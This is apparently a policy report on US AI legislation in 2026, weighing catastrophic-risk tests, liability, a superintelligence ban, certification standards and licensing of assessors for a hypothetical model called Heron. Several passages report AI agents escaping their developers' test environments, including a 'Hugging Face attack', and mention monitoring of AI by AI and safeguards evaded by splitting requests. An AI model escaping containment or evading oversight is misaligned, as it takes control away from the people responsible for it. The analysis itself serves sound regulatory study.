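A severe, irreversible or probable harm can justify a heavier response. If the evidence is weak, the response should usually be temporary and produce better evidence. The rule should bind whoever can prevent the harm. Officials can then consider the responses from lightest to heaviest and choose the first one, or the first combination, that reduces the risk enough.

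Officials shouldn't add the ratings into a single score, because email fraud, which is common and well documented, could then outrank a pandemic that is improbable and hard to study.

| Risk | Severity | Reversible? | Probability | Evidence | Who can prevent it | Lightest response likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Extreme | No | Low | Moderate | Developers; sellers of DNA and equipment | Restricted access to dangerous biology; a permit if the safeguards are unproven |
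| Cyberattack | Minor to extreme | Mostly | High | Good | Developers; people who run agents; owners of the targets | Incident reports and liability; restricted access to the strongest hacking abilities |
| Loss of control | Limited so far, possibly extreme | Perhaps not | High for small escapes, unknown for a catastrophe | Weak on catastrophe | Developers | Incident reports and outside review before internal use; suspension if control fails |
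| Job loss | High for those affected | Partly | Uncertain | Payroll data; weak forecasts | Employers; Congress | Layoff reports, retraining, income support |
| Erosion of civil liberties | High | Partly | High where legal protection is weak | Varies by use | Police, agencies, employers, courts | Limits on use, warrants, a right to sue |

These ratings are judgments, and officials could reasonably disagree with them, especially on loss of control.

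For biological weapons, the lighter responses are inadequate. Disclosure could help an attacker, and an incident report would arrive after people had died. Liability fails because the damage could exceed any company's assets and investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used. An audit would show whether Larkfield had followed its plan, but the plan might be lax. A certificate would help only if someone had written a good standard for safeguards.

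The remaining responses keep the help away from dangerous people. Suppose Heron's biology help would cause $200 million in expected harm a year if anyone could use it. Restricting that help to approved laboratories would cost $20 million a year and remove 90 percent of the harm. Banning Heron would remove all of the harm but cost users $300 million in lost benefits. The restriction is worthwhile because it prevents $180 million in harm for $20 million. Banning Heron instead would cost another $280 million to prevent the remaining $20 million in harm.

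Officials also have to decide what counts as help from Heron. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Larkfield therefore couldn't defend Heron by pointing to a rival's chatbot that gives the same dangerous answers, nor could the rival defend its chatbot by pointing to Heron.

Restricted access is also a suitable response to the risk of hacking, because security staff need the same AI capabilities as hackers to find and fix weaknesses. Rules to prevent loss of control need to apply before a model is released, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

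### What a release test can't settle

Testing before release suits the risks of weapons assistance, cyberattacks and loss of control because much of the danger comes from abilities or behavior that testers can observe in the model. The developer can also act on a bad result by adding safeguards or keeping the model under closer control.

Job loss is different because the ability that causes the harm is also what customers pay for. Larkfield can train Heron to refuse questions about nerve agents and still sell it, but accounting firms would have little reason to buy Heron if it refused to do bookkeeping. Keeping Heron off the market would also save few jobs if employers could buy a similar model from someone else.

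The risk to civil liberties depends even more on what the user does with a model. A model that can pick out a face in hours of video could help police find a missing child or identify everyone at a protest, and its test score would be the same either way. Congress could require a warrant for some of these uses.

Tests can detect some civil-liberties harms. If an employer wants Heron to screen job applications, testers can submit pairs of identical résumés under names that suggest different races and compare Heron's recommendations. This works because the use is specific, but nobody could repeat it for every use of a general-purpose model before release.

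S. 2938 would require the Energy Department, in its plan for permanent oversight, to evaluate whether the systems it tests could threaten labor markets or undermine civil liberties. The department's tests could answer only a small part of that question. The FRONTIER Act leaves both subjects out of its definition of catastrophic risk, and it also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Its assessors could therefore give Heron a good report even if agencies planned to use it for mass surveillance. It would be sensible for Congress to deal with surveillance in a separate law, but without one the exclusion would leave a serious gap.

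### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act requires a very large developer to take precautions that ensure a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both. The licensed private assessors (IVOs) would judge Larkfield's plan against this standard.

Suppose Heron might cause an incident that destroys $20 billion in property, not counting falls in share prices, which the bill excludes. Everyone agrees that Heron brings $300 million a year in benefits. The tests put the yearly probability of the incident between 0.1 and 5 percent. Multiplying the probability by the damage gives an expected loss of between $20 million and $1 billion a year.

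| Yearly probability | Expected loss | Benefits minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 million | $280 million |
| 1.5% | $300 million | Zero |
| 5% | $1 billion | −$700 million |

Heron passes if the true probability is below 1.5 percent. The tests can't show whether it is, so the result depends on how the IVO treats the uncertainty.

Two honest IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to pass Heron, because there is more than one reasonable way to average the probabilities in the range. If an IVO treats every probability in the range as equally likely, the mean is 2.55 percent and the expected loss is $510 million, so Heron fails. Another IVO might think in multiples and consider a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 percent as likely as one between 1 and 5 percent. The mean is then about 1.25 percent and the expected loss is about $250 million, so Heron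 passes.

More testing would help only up to a point, because no one can run a trial that realistically simulates a full year of use by all of Heron's customers. Testers would need about 200 such trials, all without an incident, to be 95 percent confident that the probability is below 1.5 percent a year.

The benchmark also has a weakness that better tests wouldn't fix. It compares total benefits with total risk, so a developer can pass without taking a cheap precaution. If Heron's expected loss is $250 million and a $5 million monitoring system would cut it to $50 million, Larkfield should buy the system. The definition doesn't require this, because Heron's benefits already outweigh its risk. Congress could add a duty to take any precaution that costs clearly less than the harm it would prevent.

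The definition also does not specify how to count the benefits. If a rival's model already provides $250 million of the $300 million, Heron adds only $50 million and would fail at any probability above 0.25 percent. The bill sets no dollar value on a life either, although its definition of catastrophic risk covers deaths and serious injuries as well as property. The benefits go mostly to Larkfield and its customers, while the victims of an attack might never have used Heron. An IVO that only adds up benefits and harms would ignore this unfairness.

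### The case for precaution

A precautionary rule would avoid the comparison. It might keep Heron off the market until someone had shown that the yearly probability of catastrophe was below 0.1 percent, however large the benefits Larkfield predicted. Averages make sense for car crashes because they happen often enough for good and bad years to balance out. A country can't balance out a pandemic that way, and after a permanent loss of human control there might be no later years in which to recover. Waiting also usually keeps both choices open, since Larkfield can release Heron next year but can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

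But waiting can also do irreversible harm. If Heron would speed up the search for a drug, some patients might die before a slower search found it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary rule gives no real guidance, because regulation creates its own risks, which the rule would also forbid. A 0.1 percent limit would also amount to a ban if no available test could show that a model met it.

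A short delay is easier to defend when it would produce evidence that could change the decision. Suppose Heron's yearly probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 5 percent, and a three-month study costing $10 million would show which. Releasing Heron immediately has an expected net loss of $210 million over the year, and refusing to release it gains nothing. If the study is done first and finds the lower probability, Heron can be sold for the remaining nine months, with an expected net gain of $210 million. Because that result has a 50 percent chance, the expected gain is $105 million, or $95 million after the cost of the study.

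If the study could only narrow the range to between 0.2 and 4 percent, the official would face much the same decision three months later. An official who orders a delay should therefore say which results would lead to release and which to refusal.

### Hawley's alternative: make companies pay

Hawley's plan of late September 2026 would make companies pay for damage caused by agents they had designed recklessly. MeriTalk reported that it would also hold users responsible for deploying agents recklessly. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley said he didn't know whether AI threatened human existence. He complained that companies warned of disaster while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products might do.

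Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill by 1 October, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Their AI Agent Accountability Act covers only hacking, so it is narrower than Hawley's slogan about paying for what you break. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop the activity.

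Most of Shavell's considerations favor using liability to address hacking by agents. Developers understand their agents better than any regulator does, and can often tell from their logs which agent did what. A hospital or bank that suffers an attack has lawyers and a strong reason to sue. Most attacks would also cost less than a large developer is worth. If a company couldn't pay, its executives might still fear prison, and Murphy says the bill would force them to "develop responsibly or face prison time".

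The case is weaker when attackers download a model and run it on their own computers, because the developer has no logs and victims may never learn which model was involved.

Test results would often decide these cases. If Larkfield's own evaluation showed that Heron could take over a simulated corporate network, the company couldn't deny knowing that Heron could hack. That gives Larkfield an incentive not to run the evaluation. The words "had reason to know" reduce that incentive, since a prosecutor could argue that any frontier developer should expect this ability. Compulsory government testing, as in S. 2938, would reduce the incentive further.

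Courts would also have to decide which safeguards were reasonable. Krishnan reported that METR's Chris Painter told the September hearing that agents act so fast and so often that people frequently can't supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A jury might have to decide whether monitoring by AI was adequate. In the Hugging Face attack, it might have had to decide whether OpenAI's isolated test environment was a reasonable safeguard for agents that could break out of it.

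RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that liability should fall on the people who commit a crime, and compares the proposal to making car manufacturers pay when robbers escape in their cars. The comparison is fair for the article's example, in which Chinese hackers impersonated Trump administration officials, but it works badly for the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents broke out while the company that made them was testing them. RedState also warns that heavy penalties would slow American companies in the race with China. They probably would slow some products, but a company that avoids a costly attack also avoids the investigation and loss of customers that would follow.

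Hawley distrusts the alternatives to liability that AI companies favor, and at the hearing he rejected giving them an antitrust exemption or a role in writing the regulations. An advantage of liability is that a company has less influence over a jury than over the agency that regulates it every day.

Other proposals would cover more kinds of harm. Hawley's AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill with Senator Richard Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims for harm they cause, according to Sen. Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat circulated a draft on 7 October that would make it easier for victims to sue developers. Even under the broadest of these laws, a developer could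 not pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

### The Sanders-Casar ban and pause

Liability also works only if courts still function after the harm. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prevent a disaster so complete that courts might not survive it. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September and in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

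The pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in most of the other federal bills. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Afterwards, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get final approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order companies to disconnect, modify or disable dangerous systems.

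Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, requires a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system exactly as good as people at most office work would have met the early definition but not the later one. Testers would still need to know whether "human" means an average adult or a leading expert.

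Testing a finished model can't enforce a ban on developing it, because the developer has already built it by then. A full test of whether a system can disempower humanity would also be unsafe to run. The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

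These characteristics are easier to test for. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If "capacity" means what Heron could do with its safeguards off, safeguards alone wouldn't make the model legal, and Larkfield would have to remove the chemical knowledge itself. The sponsors may want that, since under their summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But Congress should say so, and should set a limit on how much help a model can give and still be legal.

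Clear limits are especially important because the penalties are severe. People who recklessly violate some provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business. Unlike a company that can weigh its enriched uranium, an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training.

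The case for the ban rests on irreversibility and on signs that companies are already losing control. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points to escapes by systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and claims that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach involving Hugging Face. It also quotes past promises by all three companies to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. On this view, the bill would hold them to those promises. Several employees of AI companies agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

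Those escapes are strong evidence that companies' controls can fail, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligent system would destroy humanity, because none of the systems involved was close to doing so. How much weight to give the escapes depends on how likely someone already thought such a catastrophe was.

Suppose a pause would cost the country $200 billion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a low figure for anything close to human extinction. The pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 2 percentage points. If half the danger comes from developers abroad who keep working, a domestic pause can achieve that only if the total chance is at least 4 percent. Scholz would presumably consider the pause worthwhile, but someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent would not.

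The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, which would let a pause remove more of the danger. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would encourage superintelligence, so an agreement is unlikely soon. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, but the group's Brendan Steinhauser called for a more measured approach.

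Blaze Media warns that the new department could be abused for political ends. An official who decides which AI systems may exist could favor companies that support the president, and the bill's board of scientific experts would only advise. Fixed terms and a right to appeal in court would reduce that danger, although the president can normally fire a cabinet secretary at any time.

The pause can't end until the department is fully staffed, which gives the president still more power. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one that disliked the pause could fill them quickly and issue weak rules. The ban on modifying systems could also do harm during the pause. Unless the ban has an exception for safety repairs, Larkfield couldn't retrain Heron to block a newly discovered method of getting weapons advice. Congress could add that exception, set a date on which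 the pause expires unless both chambers vote to extend it, and write minimum safety rules into the bill.

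## Writing standards and certifying against them

An official who wants Heron certified first needs a written standard to certify it against. A design standard sets out what the developer must build, a performance standard sets a result the system must reach in a test, and a management standard sets out how the company must run itself. The table applies each kind to the danger that customers will use Heron to break into other people's computer networks.

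| Kind | Sample clause | What an inspector would check | How to comply without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | "The developer shall run every request through a filter and block any that the filter scores above 0.8 for network intrusion." | The filter's settings and a sample of its logs | Choose a filter that hardly ever gives a score above 0.8 |
| Performance | "In 200 attempts by skilled testers, each lasting up to eight hours, the public version of the model shall help complete the reference attack no more than twice." | The testers' records, and whether they tested the version on sale | Train the model to refuse that one attack, or repeat the test until it passes |
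| Management | "The developer shall name an officer for cyber misuse, who shall review the risk every quarter and record a decision." | The appointment, the minutes and interviews with staff | Hold the meeting, record the risk and accept it every time |

The design clause is the easiest to inspect, because an inspector only has to check whether the filter is running. But Larkfield would have to keep running it even after its engineers found a better defense. Design clauses work best for precautions whose absence wouldn't show up in a test of the model, such as encrypting every stored copy of the weights.

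The performance clause lets Larkfield choose its defenses, but a model that misses the clause's target can pass by luck. The target is a success rate of 1 percent. A model with a true rate of 2 percent would pass a series of 200 independent attempts about 24 percent of the time. If Larkfield ran five series and submitted the best one, that model would pass about 74 percent of the time. The inspector would therefore need to see every series Larkfield ran.

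A management clause can cover dangers that nobody knows how to test for yet. But complying with one shows little about how dangerous Heron is, since two companies could hold identical quarterly reviews while one sold a much more dangerous model. Tests for network intrusion already exist, so a standard for that risk should rely mainly on the performance clause, with a management clause requiring the company to keep and hand over all its test records.

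### What S. 3312 would have required

Under S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act*, as the Senate Commerce Committee reported it in 2024, a system counts as critical-impact if it meets two conditions. First, it must help make decisions about collecting or analyzing people's biometric data without their consent, directly managing critical infrastructure such as power or water, or government action in criminal justice. Second, it must pose a significant risk to safety or violate constitutional rights. Systems that serve only the Defense Department or an intelligence agency are exempt.

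Used as an ordinary chatbot, Heron would fall outside this definition, even if it could help a customer make a nerve agent. But if a private power company retrained Heron on its own data to help run the grid, the company would be the system's "deployer" and would have to certify it. Larkfield would only have to tell the company about Heron's training data and its known or foreseeable capabilities, limitations and risks. A city that did the same thing with its own water system wouldn't have to certify anything, because the duty applies only to nongovernmental organizations.

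The power company would also have to assess the system's risks at least 30 days before switching it on. The assessment would mostly cover management practices, such as how the company decides how much risk management it needs "based on the organization's risk tolerance". A company with a high tolerance could therefore describe a thin program and still comply. The company would then have 90 days to send Commerce a report, which could arrive two months after the system went live. Commerce could ask questions but could not block the system based on the report.

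Before issuing testing standards, Commerce would have to write a three-year plan and submit it to Congress and to an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, consumer groups and unions. The committee's duties would include steering Commerce towards performance-based standards that fit with those of private standards bodies. Each standard would go through public comment, then take effect between 180 days and a year after Commerce issued it, unless the Secretary found good cause for a different date.

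If the same text became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 1 March 2028 to finish the plan. With six months for public comment after that, the first standard could take effect on 28 February 2029. Until a standard existed, Commerce could not enforce its requirements.

Once Commerce issued a standard on a subject, the company would no longer have to answer the Secretary's requests for information on that subject. The bill also protects confidential business information, and a company might claim that this includes its test results. Officials could end up with a signed certificate but less right to see the evidence behind it than they had before the standard. Congress should require companies to keep the evidence and produce it on request.

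S. 3312's certification section closely resembles the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, under which manufacturers certify their own cars. Federal regulators buy some of those cars and test them. S. 3312 would let Commerce investigate violations and would require the department's plan to include a way to determine compliance, but it doesn't require spot checks.

A company can't certify a system if reasonable care would have shown the certificate to be materially false. The penalty looks severe, since the fine can reach twice the system's value. Suppose the power company's system is worth $40 million, proper testing costs $2 million, and Commerce would catch a false certificate 5 percent of the time. With the maximum fine of $80 million, the expected cost of skipping the tests would be $4 million, so testing would be worthwhile.

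But together, the enforcement provisions let a company avoid the fine by fixing the problem after Commerce finds it. If the late fix costs $3 million, skipping the tests has an expected cost of only $150,000. The power to ban a system after an intentional violation adds some deterrence, but Commerce would have to prove intent. Congress could prevent this by punishing the false certificate itself, even if the company later fixes the system.

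### Whether the revived bill keeps self-certification

*US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reported on 30 July that Klobuchar expected to advance an AI risk bill with Thune "immediately" after the August recess. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. But by the end of September the talks had stopped. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on the bill and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

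The sponsors' public statements don't show whether the revived bill keeps the certification scheme. Senator Klobuchar's office describes the old bill as creating "baseline accountability" in high-risk areas such as managing critical infrastructure. Her statement on the new bill, quoted by Reuters in September, is about AI models and calls for "requiring developers to work with government experts" to verify and test them. That would be a different scheme, because it would put duties on Larkfield as well as the power company and bring in outside testers. WLRN, citing a Politico report based on unnamed sources, said drafts of the bill made AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

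If Commerce seldom used the auditing powers that the negotiators were discussing, companies would in practice still certify themselves most of the time.

At least one original cosponsor now wants more than self-certification. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, listed "robust third-party evaluation requirements" among his priorities after the election, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the same article, Cruz said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

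In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition that wanted government-set standards and independent audits. S. 3312 would have the government set the standards but would not require the audits. The coalition complained that companies have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents, which is a fair argument against relying on companies' signed certifications, although it is weaker evidence against power companies than against AI developers.

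### The voluntary route

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell have proposed giving CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, a permanent place in law. Their *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would have the office help write "voluntary, consensus-based technical standards" for testing AI systems. These could cover training data, testing data, finished models and the computing centers that run them. The bill expressly adds no enforcement authority.

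The bill encourages companies to share information by limiting access to it. Material that a company marks confidential would be exempt from public records requests, and only the company and CAISI could see it. Under those terms, a developer might show CAISI a failed test that it would never publish. But CAISI could publish only combined, anonymous findings from the material, so a customer couldn't find out which model had failed.

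Its most useful provision for any future certificate is a modest plan for CAISI to catalog existing tests and check whether they work. Another section would set up a program with the national laboratories to develop automated tests that others can reproduce, with classified facilities for the most dangerous subjects if necessary. Commerce would need this work even if Congress chose compulsory certification, because an official can't enforce a standard whose test gives different results each time.

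Voluntary standards can gain legal force indirectly. A hospital's contract could require its AI supplier to meet one. A jury deciding whether Larkfield had "reasonable safeguards" under the Hawley-Murphy bill could compare them with the published standard. But a company that expects to fail a voluntary standard can ignore it until a customer requires compliance or a court takes the standard into account.

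Even this approach has had trouble in Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024, with broad industry support, but its sponsors failed to attach it to that year's defense bill. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* attributes the failure to resistance from a few Republican senators, including Cruz.

None of the bills that the House Science Committee cleared in July had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena, who quoted Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". If those bills passed without the FRONTIER Act, the government would have better support for research and testing, but developers would still decide what to do about the results.

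The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance for organizations that use AI agents. The guidance would cover tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the bill to be among the cybersecurity proposals in the next Congress. Such guidance could help a bank control the agents on its own network, but it would do little about an attacker's agents.

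### Who should sign the certificate

The performance clause for Heron calls for up to 1,600 hours of testing. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year and works 1,800 hours, repeating all the tests would cost about $360,000, excluding computing costs. Ten full-time testers would need four weeks.

| Who certifies | Extra cost | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Little, because it already tests its own models | None | Days, once its own tests are done |
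| Private firm | About $360,000, plus the firm's margin | Depends on who chooses and pays the firm | About four weeks |
| Government | About $360,000, from taxes or fees | Separate from the developer, but open to political pressure | About four weeks, plus any wait |

For a developer with Larkfield's revenue, $360,000 is trivial, but a four-week delay could cost far more. A small company adapting someone else's model might struggle with both the expense and the delay. These burdens are the best argument for self-certification, particularly for systems that can do only limited harm.

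With private certification, Larkfield could hire whichever firm had the lowest standards, unless the government licensed the firms or assigned them. Government certification would prevent this, but developers could face long waits. CAISI's $10 million budget might pay for 25 specialists, who could complete about 28 test series a year if they did nothing else. Five developers that each changed a model every month would need 60 test series a year.

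A mixed scheme would use the available testers better. Companies could certify compliance with design and management clauses, since following these leaves records that an inspector can check later. Outsiders would run the performance tests on the most capable models, and government staff would repeat a random sample. If they repeated one test series in ten, 60 certificates a year would require 9,600 hours, a year's work for between five and six specialists.

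### Why a certificate tied to a benchmark goes out of date

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI developers long used to compare their models. A program tests each solution to decide whether it is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

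That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the one their writers expected, a model that always wrote good code could score only about 84 percent. A certificate that required 90 percent would then favor models that had memorized the expected answers. A rule meant to catch models capable of dangerous hacking could miss one that scored below the limit only because the tests rejected its correct solutions.

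Suppose a federal standard had named SWE-bench Verified, and Commerce had proposed a replacement on the day of the audit. If Commerce had taken six months to hear comments and issue the replacement, the new standard could not have taken effect until 19 February 2027 under S. 3312's ordinary timetable. For almost a year, companies would have kept certifying their systems against a test that its best-known user had abandoned.

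FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a test can become too easy for the best models. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the best models.

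The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from the original 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published in June 2026 as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The correction dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 percent on the whole set would be about 9 percent on the sound problems. Flawed problems therefore explain only a small part of the rise.

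If an official in July 2025 had required a special review for any model that scored above 50 percent, no model would have needed one at the time. By September 2026, the rule would have applied to the best model but would not have shown how far the model exceeded the limit. Even the two-year updates in S. 3312 could come too late, because this test went from nearly impossible to nearly useless in 14 months.

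A certificate for an older model doesn't become invalid just because newer models score higher. A model that scored 5 percent on a mathematics test in 2025 has the same mathematical ability today unless someone has changed the model. But a certificate that it lacks a dangerous ability can become wrong if testers find better tools or instructions for drawing that ability out. A certificate for its safeguards may become wrong sooner, because attackers share new tricks and can use newer models to invent more.

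### Renewal, and certificates for changed models

A certificate should state the exact version of the model, its safeguards, the version of the test, how much effort the testers made and an expiry date. At first, findings about safeguards could reasonably be valid for six months, and findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability for a year. These periods are judgments, and Commerce could lengthen them if renewed tests kept producing the same results.

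The legal standard should specify the harm, the acceptable failure rate and the required degree of confidence, but leave the test questions to a separate bank. Testers could then replace leaked or faulty questions without waiting for a new regulation. Developers would reasonably worry that a new set might be harder, so testers could give both sets to the same few models. If those models averaged 40 percent on the old set and 30 percent on the new one, officials would need to adjust the limit before using the new set.

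The standard should also specify when a test must be retired. Clear grounds would include evidence that developers had trained on the questions, an audit that finds many errors in the answer key, and scores so high that the test no longer distinguishes the leading models. Certificates based on a retired test could remain valid for a short period, perhaps 60 days, while companies retested their models. That period would be too long if the flaw had hidden a serious danger.

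A substantial modification, meaning a change large enough to require a new risk assessment, should end the part of the certificate it affects. S. 3312's certification section doesn't say when a company must certify again. The bill requires companies to update their risk assessments only every two years, when a company may find that it made no "significant changes", a phrase the bill never defines. A list of qualifying changes would give companies clearer instructions.

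| Change to Heron | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|
| Further training | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards |
| New tools, such as internet access | Tests of dangerous abilities, using the tools |
| A different filter or looser refusals | Tests of safeguards |
| A new high-risk use, such as running part of the grid | Tests for that use |
| A new screen layout or price | Nothing |

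Repeating all 200 attempts after every small update would be excessive. Larkfield could instead run 50, then run the full 200 if three or more succeeded. If Heron's true success rate were still 1 percent, this check would raise a false alarm about 1 percent of the time. It would detect a rise to 10 percent about 89 percent of the time, but a rise to 5 percent only about 46 percent of the time.

Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates made attacks 20 percent more likely to succeed, the success rate would rise from 1 percent to about 6 percent, although no single update would look important. Larkfield should therefore compare each new version with the one originally certified, and run the full series after a fixed number of updates even if every short check finds no problem.

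## Licensing the organizations that check developers

Officials can rely on outside assessors only if they can tell careful ones from careless ones. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2026, would therefore license the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that assess the largest developers. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position the bill would create, would issue the licenses.

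### Two separate checks

The bill requires two kinds of outside review, and only the second needs a licensed reviewer.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must get it | Large developers | Very large developers, in addition to the audit |
| What it asks | Did the developer follow its own safety plan? | Are the plan and the precautions good enough? |
| Who does it | An outside firm with relevant experience | A licensed IVO |
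| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| What the Attorney General may see | A redacted copy | The full report, on request |

Suppose Larkfield's plan forbids releasing a model if customers could get useful help with more than five of the 40 chemistry tasks. Larkfield's testers ask Heron directly for help with each task and get it for three. An auditor checks the records and correctly reports that Larkfield followed its plan. An IVO then splits each request into a dozen innocent-looking questions and gets help with 19 tasks. Larkfield has still followed its plan, but the plan is inadequate because it relies on a test that a patient attacker can get around.

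The last row of the table looks like a drafting mistake. If Larkfield broke its plan, the Attorney General or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports could take it to court. But either would be entitled to only a redacted copy of the audit that found the breach. Congress could fix this by extending the right to see full IVO reports to cover full audits as well.

To keep auditors independent, the bill forbids developers to tie an auditor's fee to the findings, but it doesn't extend this ban to IVOs, whose conclusions matter more. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could include the ban there.

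### What an applicant must show

Under section 3(c), an applicant for an IVO license would submit a plan describing the tests and methods it would use to judge a developer's precautions, and how it would keep those tests and methods up to date. The plan would also explain how the applicant would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them. It would name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

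To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses meet the bill's benchmark. The benchmark requires a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No applicant could satisfy the second requirement if it is read literally, because an assessor can find a weak safeguard but can't make the developer replace it. It would be better to require a finding that the plan is adequate to determine whether a model meets the benchmark.

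The Under Secretary could test applicants as well as read their plans. Government testers might plant ten weaknesses in a model's safeguards and require each applicant to find at least eight. An applicant that typically finds half of them would pass about 5 percent of the time. But one that typically finds four fifths would pass only about 68 percent of the time, so a fair test would need more than ten weaknesses.

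The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a license:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fall short of the benchmark.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the bill.

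An IVO could keep its license after a model fell short if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This defense is fair, but it gives an IVO a reason to recommend every correction it can think of. A report with 80 recommendations would protect the IVO better than one with only the five that matter, but it would be less useful to everyone else.

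The rule on obsolete methods could also force the Under Secretary to revoke every license at once if someone discovered a new way around safeguards that no IVO's tests could detect. Another provision requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when to impose "corrective action or loss of license", which suggests that the bill allows a milder response. Congress should explicitly give IVOs a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to update their methods.

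### One assessment from contract to report

Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. The Under Secretary's licensing rules would be due 180 days later, on 28 August. If an invented assessor called Pellworth received the first license on 1 March 2028, Larkfield would have a year to hire an IVO. If it signed with Pellworth on the last day, Pellworth's first report would be due by about 1 September 2029, two and a half years after the bill became law.

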